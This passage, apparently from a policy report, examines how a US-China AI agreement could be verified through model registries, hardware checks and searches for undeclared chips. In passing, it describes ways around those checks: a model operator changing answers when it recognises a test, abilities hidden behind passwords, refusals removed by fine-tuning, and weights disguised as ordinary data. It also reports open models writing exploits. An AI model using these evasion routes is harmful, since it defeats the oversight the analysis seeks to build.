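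Even a list of families has gaps. In August 2020, two months after the new schedules took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with an agent similar to the newly listed ones, according to Arms Control Today's *Novichok Used in Russia, OPCW Finds* (2020). The Convention still covers such cases because it bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. Listing a chemical adds duties, such as declaring and destroying stocks. An agreement on AI could similarly ban models with a particular dangerous ability, whether or not they were listed. The list would then help inspectors recognise known cases without limiting what the agreement prohibits.

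The comparison with chemistry fails in several ways. A chemist can determine an unknown molecule's structure from a sample, but a Verifier can't reconstruct a model's weights from its answers alone, or read its abilities from its weights. Other laboratories can make a listed chemical and repeat the measurement. A secret model exists only where its developer has put it, so independent evaluators would need the developer's cooperation or a neutral facility.

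A nerve agent's spectrum doesn't change because an inspector is measuring it, but a model's operator can recognise a test and change the model's answers. A spectrum also helps a laboratory detect a nerve agent without supplying any of it, whereas anyone given a stored copy of a dangerous model has the model itself.

### Keeping up with new versions

If each of the 500 models in the earlier example had 20 new versions a year, the administrators would receive 10,000 versions annually, or about 27 a day. A committee that met twice a year would have to review 5,000 at each meeting, not counting the different number formats. Admission would therefore have to be largely automatic, with human reviewers concentrating on the most important models.

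McKernon and colleagues propose reducing the work by having developers group similar models into families. Developers would submit a full entry only for a version that exceeded the rest of its family by, for example, 20 percent in size, computation, training data or a dangerous ability. They would report lesser versions by name alone. The idea comes partly from US drug regulation, which lets a manufacturer register several strengths of a medicine together if they have the same active ingredient.

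The shortcut would be risky in an arms-control agreement because removing a model's refusals leaves its size unchanged and adds almost nothing to the computation or data. The test for dangerous abilities might catch the change, but McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that reliable tests of this kind don't yet exist. Every version that runs on governed hardware should therefore have its own digest, even if it doesn't need a full set of tests.

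The amount of testing could depend on the type of change. If a developer has only rounded the weights, the neutral facility can repeat the conversion and compare digests, provided the entry includes the complete recipe. It would still have to test the rounded model for bad behaviour that appears only after rounding. A fine-tuned version would need at least the tests for dangerous abilities and refusals, and a newly trained model would need all the tests.

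Entries also need updating, and McKernon and colleagues propose that developers confirm or correct theirs twice a year. Under an agreement between states, some events should trigger an immediate update, such as the discovery that a model has a dangerous ability. Administrators can then use the links between parent and child models to find every registered descendant of that model and suspend or retest it. If the database identified ancestors only by family name, administrators might miss a merged model that a different company had registered under another name.

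A model's entry should stay in the database after the model loses its approval. An inspector reading a chip's loading record from last March needs to know which models were approved then. The database should therefore add a dated change of status and leave the earlier record intact.

### Who holds the data

McKernon and colleagues want each government to run its own register, partly so that officials develop technical expertise. Nearly everything in the register would be confidential, but the public could check whether a particular model is registered. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that governments sometimes fail to protect secrets. In 2015 a hacking group based in China breached the US Office of Personnel Management, affecting 22.1 million records. A joint database of American and Chinese models would be a far more attractive target than those records.

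The two states could reduce the danger by dividing each entry in two. The first part would contain an entry number, the digest, the model's current status and the signatures of those who approved it. Both states would hold identical copies of this part and of the shared signature log. The second part would contain the test results, weight statistics and recorded answers, and would stay in the neutral facility. Inspectors in a data centre would need only the first part.

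Hiding which freely downloadable model an army uses, for example, would require computing the model's digest with a secret random number. The chip would have to use the same number when it hashes the weights, so the database must store the number and the chip must receive it securely.

Test results can be more sensitive than they look. Harack and colleagues imagine a Verifier testing whether a Prover's model recognises a particular camouflage pattern. A poor score would reveal a weakness in the Prover's military. The Prover would therefore want assurance that the tests serve only their declared purpose, and might agree to disclose only whether the model passed.

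The Prover might also want to limit which entries inspectors can search. The OPCW gives its inspectors a smaller version of its database for use on site, with software for selecting parts of it. Inspectors need the inspected state's agreement to use data on chemicals outside the schedules. A similar rule in an AI agreement could let inspectors compare a model with the prohibited entries but not with every commercial model in the database. Otherwise an inspection might reveal that a company had copied a foreign competitor's product, which is a matter for the courts.

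### False entries and disputed matches

A developer might submit a false entry to avoid stricter rules. Weight comparisons can test a claim about ancestry, and a training transcript can support a claim about computation. But McKernon and colleagues would accept a computing figure within 10 percent of the correct value. A developer who had used 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations could report 0.99 × 10²⁶ and stay under their threshold without breaking the accuracy rule. Negotiators could avoid this by applying the threshold to the highest figure consistent with the report.

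A state that vouches for an entry should have something to lose if the entry is false. Harack and colleagues suggest this in a related proposal for registering training algorithms. Each entry would be little more than a digest and an owner, but a domestic regulator would examine the algorithm and publish its judgment. If an international check later found a violation, the regulator would lose credibility. An agreement could also require developers to reveal old algorithms after a few years, when they had lost most of their value, and the digest would show whether the revealed code was genuine. Sealed test reports could be opened after a few years too, so anyone who falsified one would know that the other side would eventually read it.

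An accusing state, too, can submit false entries. It might propose a rival's harmless model for the prohibited list or supply biased reference answers. The neutral facility should therefore produce all the reference data itself, with evaluators from both states present.

Requiring consensus among evaluators protects both sides from a biased entry, but also lets either side block a correct one. The Novichok amendment went ahead despite an objection because the decision passed to a conference of all the member states. In an agreement between two states, the states would have no larger body to appeal to unless they created one, so a disputed model would raise the same veto problem as joint signatures. They could set a short deadline for resolving the dispute and, until then, allow the model to run only for limited purposes or on a limited number of chips.

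## Models that exist outside the checked hardware

A state could pass every check described so far while running a forbidden model in a building that no inspector visits. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can verify that governed hardware follows the rules but are not designed to prove anything about how other chips are used. The seriousness of this gap depends on how many chips are outside the agreement and what the agreement is meant to prevent.

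### Where governed hardware ends

An agreement might cover only data centres above a certain size, or exempt chips sold before it took effect. It would also cover only hardware in member countries, and a member could rent chips in a non-member country. Harack and colleagues note that verification may have to account for what non-members can do. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks says that a real agreement between the United States and China would need cooperation from other states that host chips and cloud services.

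Even if an agreement covers nearly all advanced AI chips, the remaining chips could run many copies of a forbidden model. Suppose the two states have one million of these chips, the agreement governs 95 percent of them, and each copy of the model requires eight chips. The other 50,000 chips could run 50,000/8 = 6,250 copies at once.

Kimi K3, a leading downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fills about 1.56 terabytes and realistically needs at least eight chips to run. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, the makers of vLLM, a program for running models, call for at least eight NVIDIA GB300 chips. The software organisation Mozilla lists 64 or more chips in its own set-up.

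| Share of chips ungoverned | Chips | Copies at 8 chips each | Copies at 64 chips each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 6,250 | 781 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1,250 | 156 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 125 | 15 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 1 | 0 |

Training a model takes far more computing than running it. If each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 50,000 chips would take about 58 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, the level at which McKernon and colleagues would require registration. A thousand chips would take about eight years. Shrinking the gap from 5 percent (50,000 chips) to 0.1 percent (1,000 chips) would therefore make secret training on that scale impractical, but the remaining chips could still run 125 copies of an already trained model.

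### Models that anyone can download

A state that wants a capable model outside governed hardware may not have to train one, because developers of open-weight models publish the weights, and anyone with enough chips can run and alter them. Nobody can recall the copies, and the UK's AI Security Institute calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as reported in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. A Verifier can hash a published model and recognise the same file on a governed chip, but the hash doesn't help it find copies on ungoverned hardware.

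The best open models are only months behind the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. The engineer Sebastian Raschka measures the gap as the time between an open model's release and the date when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well on a fixed index of benchmarks. By this measure, most leading open models were two to six months behind when they came out, according to HeadTopics' Japanese-language article *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, led with 368.

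Epoch AI, a research group, found that open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026 on its own index. The size of the gap depends partly on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, deliberately or not, so the private figure may be more accurate.

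The gap is also wider for people with little hardware. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 below. A hobbyist can't run anything close to the leading models, but a government can easily get a server with eight chips.

Governments may restrict future releases. In July, MacCarthy's *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026) reported that China was moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed. Officials from two Chinese agencies have since visited laboratories to discuss possible limits on releasing the most advanced models, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovenian commentary in Delo. Such limits could widen the gap between open and closed models but wouldn't affect models that people have already downloaded.

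### Refuse, test or restrict

Negotiators also have to decide how governed hardware should treat models from outside. Harack and colleagues raise the possibility of a "bright line" between verified and unverified models. Governed hardware would refuse to run any unknown model, and members would strictly control where copies of their own models went. Two milder options are to admit an unknown model after testing it, or to run it under restrictions without waiting for a test.

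| Cost to | Refuse | Admit after testing | Run under restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers can't study outside models on governed chips | Tests delay each experiment | Small experiments can go ahead, but large ones can't |
| Fine-tuning | Developers have to do it under supervision | Each version needs at least some tests | Developers can try many versions and submit only the best |
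| Open models | Users lose models whose training nobody supervised | Users wait for somebody to submit the model | Users can study a model but can't build a large service on it |
| Secrecy | Developers have to open their training records to checks | Private weights have to go to a neutral facility | Weights can stay private, but inspectors have to check the restrictions |

Refusal gives the strongest assurance about a model's origin. If the Verifier has a reliable record of the training, it knows more than it could learn by testing the finished model, especially if the developer has hidden an ability behind a password. But a strict version would stop ordinary development, because training produces new weights at every step and developers regularly run unfinished models to measure their progress. An approved training plan would have to cover those intermediate versions too.

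Harack and colleagues warn that a bright line may be impractical because open models are so widely used. MacCarthy cites an analyst who put Chinese open models at more than a third of business use on OpenRouter. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由* reports another estimate, which put Chinese models at 63 percent in the first week of July 2026, up from 4.5 percent in early 2025. When the White House suggested in late July that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models, NVIDIA's chief executive published a letter opposing restrictions on open models. Within about a week, 235 companies had signed it, including Google and OpenAI.

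Data centres that refuse to run certain models could also hurt defenders more than attackers. When hackers attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, safeguards on closed models blocked the company's requests for help, so it defended itself with GLM, an open model from China's Zhipu, according to @IT. If governed data centres had refused to run GLM, a company that relied on them would have lost this option, while an attacker with a few chips of its own could have kept using the model.

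Testing would allow useful outside models to run on governed chips, but somebody has to submit them. The publisher may be in a country that hasn't joined the agreement, so the first company that wanted to use the model would often have to submit it. The testing facility would also need enough capacity for the thousands of new versions that might arrive each year. When an open model failed, the facility could keep it off governed chips but couldn't remove it from the internet.

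An inference plan could restrict an unknown model to a few chips with no outside connection. This isolation would stop the model from attacking other computers, but its user could still get instructions from it for making a weapon. The agreement would also have to cap the total number of chips used by unknown models. If it only limited each model to 64 chips, a Prover could submit 1,000 slightly different files and occupy 64,000 chips. Even a total cap of 1 percent of a million chips would leave room for 1,250 copies of a model that runs on eight chips.

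The policies work better together. Unknown models could start on a small, isolated pool of chips, where researchers could study them immediately, and move to ordinary governed chips after passing the tests. For the most powerful models, an agreement could also require a supervised training record. This combination would keep untested models out of large services without delaying every experiment.

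All three policies depend on a governed chip being able to recognise a model. Chips also run weather simulations and other scientific programs, so a cheat could disguise a model's weights as ordinary data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists identifying disguised weights among the unsolved problems for checks built into chips.

Harack and colleagues also discuss making open models harder to misuse. Researchers have had some success with models that resist fine-tuning. They aim to make removing a safeguard take about as much computing as training a similar model from scratch. But testers use fine-tuning to uncover hidden abilities, so the same technique could help a developer hide one. Users would also be unable to fix hazards they found later.

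### Searching for undeclared chips

An agreement can shrink the gap by looking for chips that nobody has declared. Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, divide the search in two. The Verifier has to find undeclared work inside known data centres, and it has to find hidden data centres, including large collections of chips spread over many sites. They propose six largely independent layers of verification, each of which would address both problems:

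| Layer | Undeclared work in known data centres | Hidden data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign a record of every job | Tamper-proof chips refuse forbidden work |
| Network taps | Taps reveal traffic that doesn't fit the declared jobs | Inspectors track chips from factory to destruction |
| Power and other physical sensors | Sensors reveal more activity than the declared jobs need | Tamper-proof servers refuse forbidden work |
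| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report unexplained jobs | Staff, builders or suppliers report the site |
| Interviews | Staff give inconsistent answers | Staff give inconsistent answers |
| National intelligence | Agencies intercept messages or recruit sources | Agencies intercept messages or recruit sources |

Chip tracking and tamper-proof servers could swap places in the table, because neither depends on the taps or the sensors. Baker and colleagues also list weaker aids, such as satellite images, financial audits and records from companies that supply data centres.

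The search matters because a cheat will choose the route least likely to be caught. If the Verifier would catch 99 percent of violations in declared data centres but find only 30 percent of hidden data centres, a rational cheat would build a hidden one and face a 30 percent risk of detection. Improving the fingerprint checks from 99 to 99.9 percent would not change that risk.

Smaller hidden projects are harder to detect, as chip tracking shows. Suppose the factories have recorded all one million chips, and inspectors pick some at random and ask to see them. If the Prover has secretly diverted 50,000, a sample of 100 has a 99.4 percent chance of including at least one of them. If it has diverted 1,000, inspectors need to check about 3,000 chips for a 95 percent chance. If it has diverted eight, they need to check about 312,000. A missing chip would also need investigating before anyone made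 an accusation, because chips break and owners lose track of them.

The calculation leaves out any chip that isn't on the list. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that existing chips would be a challenge, though owners might be able to account for many of them. The longer governments wait to start such a list, the more chips someone will have to trace later.

Chips with locks that block forbidden work would help even if inspectors never found the chips. However, the locks would have to withstand tampering by a state that has the chips and plenty of time. Replacing chips already in use would be expensive if their locks proved insecure. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million NVIDIA H100s would cost $120 billion. Because a lock gives power to whoever controls it, they also discuss requiring several parties to approve any action that disables chips.

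The layers that rely on people depend on AI projects being large. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its Gemini models. Keeping that many people quiet is hard, and hiding a data centre may involve even more people. A state could put one underwater to avoid satellites, for example, but few companies know how to build an underwater data centre, and their staff might talk. But a state that downloads a finished model doesn't need the developers, so it could keep a small project within a trusted group. Baker and colleagues expect automation to shrink the workforce further.

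The system was designed to oversee the use of thousands of advanced chips over several months. The 50,000 chips in the example are well within that range, but one copy of Kimi K3 on eight chips is far below it. Security features in chips and network taps might allow checks on smaller uses of a powerful model, but only if every copy stayed on monitored chips, which can't be ensured once the weights are published. Many of these technologies also still need to be built, or tested against determined attackers.

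### The case for accepting the gap

Negotiators have accepted incomplete coverage before. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and inspectors who visited a suspicious site might also spy. The article in War on the Rocks argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, rather than technical calculations. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which would have required intrusive checks. Both countries stopped testing in the atmosphere but continued underground.

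An agreement limited to governed hardware would give up the search for hidden chips in exchange for revealing less, since that search exposes more than checking a digest does. In judging whether an inventory is complete, a Verifier may learn how quickly its rival could assemble computing power in a crisis, or which sites do national security work. Better analysis increases this exposure, because an AI system that can spot a secret training run in power and network data can also work out a laboratory's schedule. The article therefore proposes that each side should be able to verify what the other has collected, kept and disclosed, but it describes a guarantee of this against a rival state as unproven.

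Checking only large data centres leaves out the ordinary office and home computers that can run small projects. Baker and colleagues point out that this limits the scope for government overreach.

A modest agreement is also easier to reach. *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, proposes that each side see enough of the other's fears and safety work that suspicion doesn't become an excuse to race. The War on the Rocks article examines a more formal version, in which both states would declare training runs above a certain size in advance. Neither would have to stop, but each would have less reason to fear a surprise. Shih and colleagues, whose paper the Safe AI Forum published on November 24, 2026, likewise suggest developing verification gradually. They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure,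 and want researchers, companies and public authorities to work out which arrangements both countries could accept. They add that more capable systems may require more ambitious measures.

Even partial checks make cheating more expensive. A state that can't use its declared data centres has to obtain other chips, house and power them, and keep the staff quiet. Baker and colleagues price an H100 at $30,000. At that price, 50,000 hidden chips would cost $1.5 billion, not including the data centre. Eight would cost $240,000, so the deterrent works mainly against large projects.

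### The case against

Some harms need very little computing. Vals, a company that evaluates AI, tested whether models could break into simulated corporate networks. An OpenAI model available only to approved users completed about 81 percent of the objectives, and an open model from DeepSeek completed 73 percent, according to Mediafax's Romanian article *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. In the harder scenario, which required moving from one company's network into another's, the OpenAI model completed 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's completed 21. Each attempt with the DeepSeek model cost about $2 to $3.

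These were controlled networks, but models can also write attacks on software that people use. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes an October 2026 experiment in which Zhipu's GLM 5.3 used security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but hadn't yet reached users to write working attacks on six releases. Each attack was triggered by a single click and cost roughly $1,000 to produce. No plausible inspection system would notice such a small amount of computing. Harack and colleagues make the same point about biological and cyber weapons, where a small amount of use might be enough, so a Verifier would have to examine a large share of all use of the model.

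A single hidden project might also matter more than all the declared ones. According to the War on the Rocks article, if a small lead in AI could become permanent, the state in front would have little reason to give its rival any warning. The rival would have a strong reason to hide a project that might close the gap. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, rejects an agreement with China because "we don't have trust and we can't verify", as quoted in the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

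Sacks's claim is too broad, because the Verifier could check parts of an agreement on governed hardware. But successful checks there are almost no evidence of compliance elsewhere, since a state with a secret data centre would take care to follow the rules in its declared ones. If the Verifier put the chance of a secret project at 10 percent before a year of successful checks, it should still put it at about 10 percent afterwards. Only the search for undeclared chips can lower that figure. A government that presented its fingerprint checks as proof of a rival's general restraint would mislead its own public.

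The case for accepting the gap is therefore strong when the danger comes from scale but weak when it comes from a few copies of one model, so the wording of the rules is important.

### Rules that survive the gap

| Rule | What it takes to break the rule outside governed hardware |
|---|---|
| Governed data centres run only tested models | Nothing outside can break it, because the rule covers only governed chips |
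| No state trains a model above a set size without declaring it | Thousands of hidden chips for months |
| No state offers an untested model to millions of people | Many chips and a service that the public can see |
| Nobody runs a particular downloadable model | About eight chips, or one for a small model |
| Nobody removes a downloadable model's refusals | A small amount of fine-tuning |
| Nobody publishes a model with a particular dangerous ability | One upload |

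Rules about large training runs and mass services remain the most effective when some models exist outside the checked hardware. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement that relies on such rules. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict dangerous research and the scale of training, while letting people keep access to current, safe applications. The restriction on research is harder to verify because a research idea doesn't need a data centre.

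A ban on publishing dangerous models is unusual because a breach is easy to see but impossible to undo. Once a model is online, a Verifier can download it, and ancestry tests may show whose model it came from. That could deter a government that wants to avoid blame, but it wouldn't stop a thief or a company in a country outside the agreement.

Even the rules about scale will weaken as developers find ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the requirement fell by two-thirds each year, a project that now needs 10,000 chips would need about 1,100 in two years and about 120 in four. Negotiators could lower the threshold to keep up, but each reduction would bring more data centres under inspection and make hidden ones harder to find.

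Baker and colleagues conclude that no agreement can permanently stop people from using a fixed amount of computing or a particular ability. They see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced models, so that governments understand new abilities and use them for defence before they spread. OpenAI and Anthropic already follow a version of this approach by giving selected security teams early access to their best models for finding software flaws. Open models are a few months behind, so those teams have about that long to find flaws, write fixes and get them onto people's computers.
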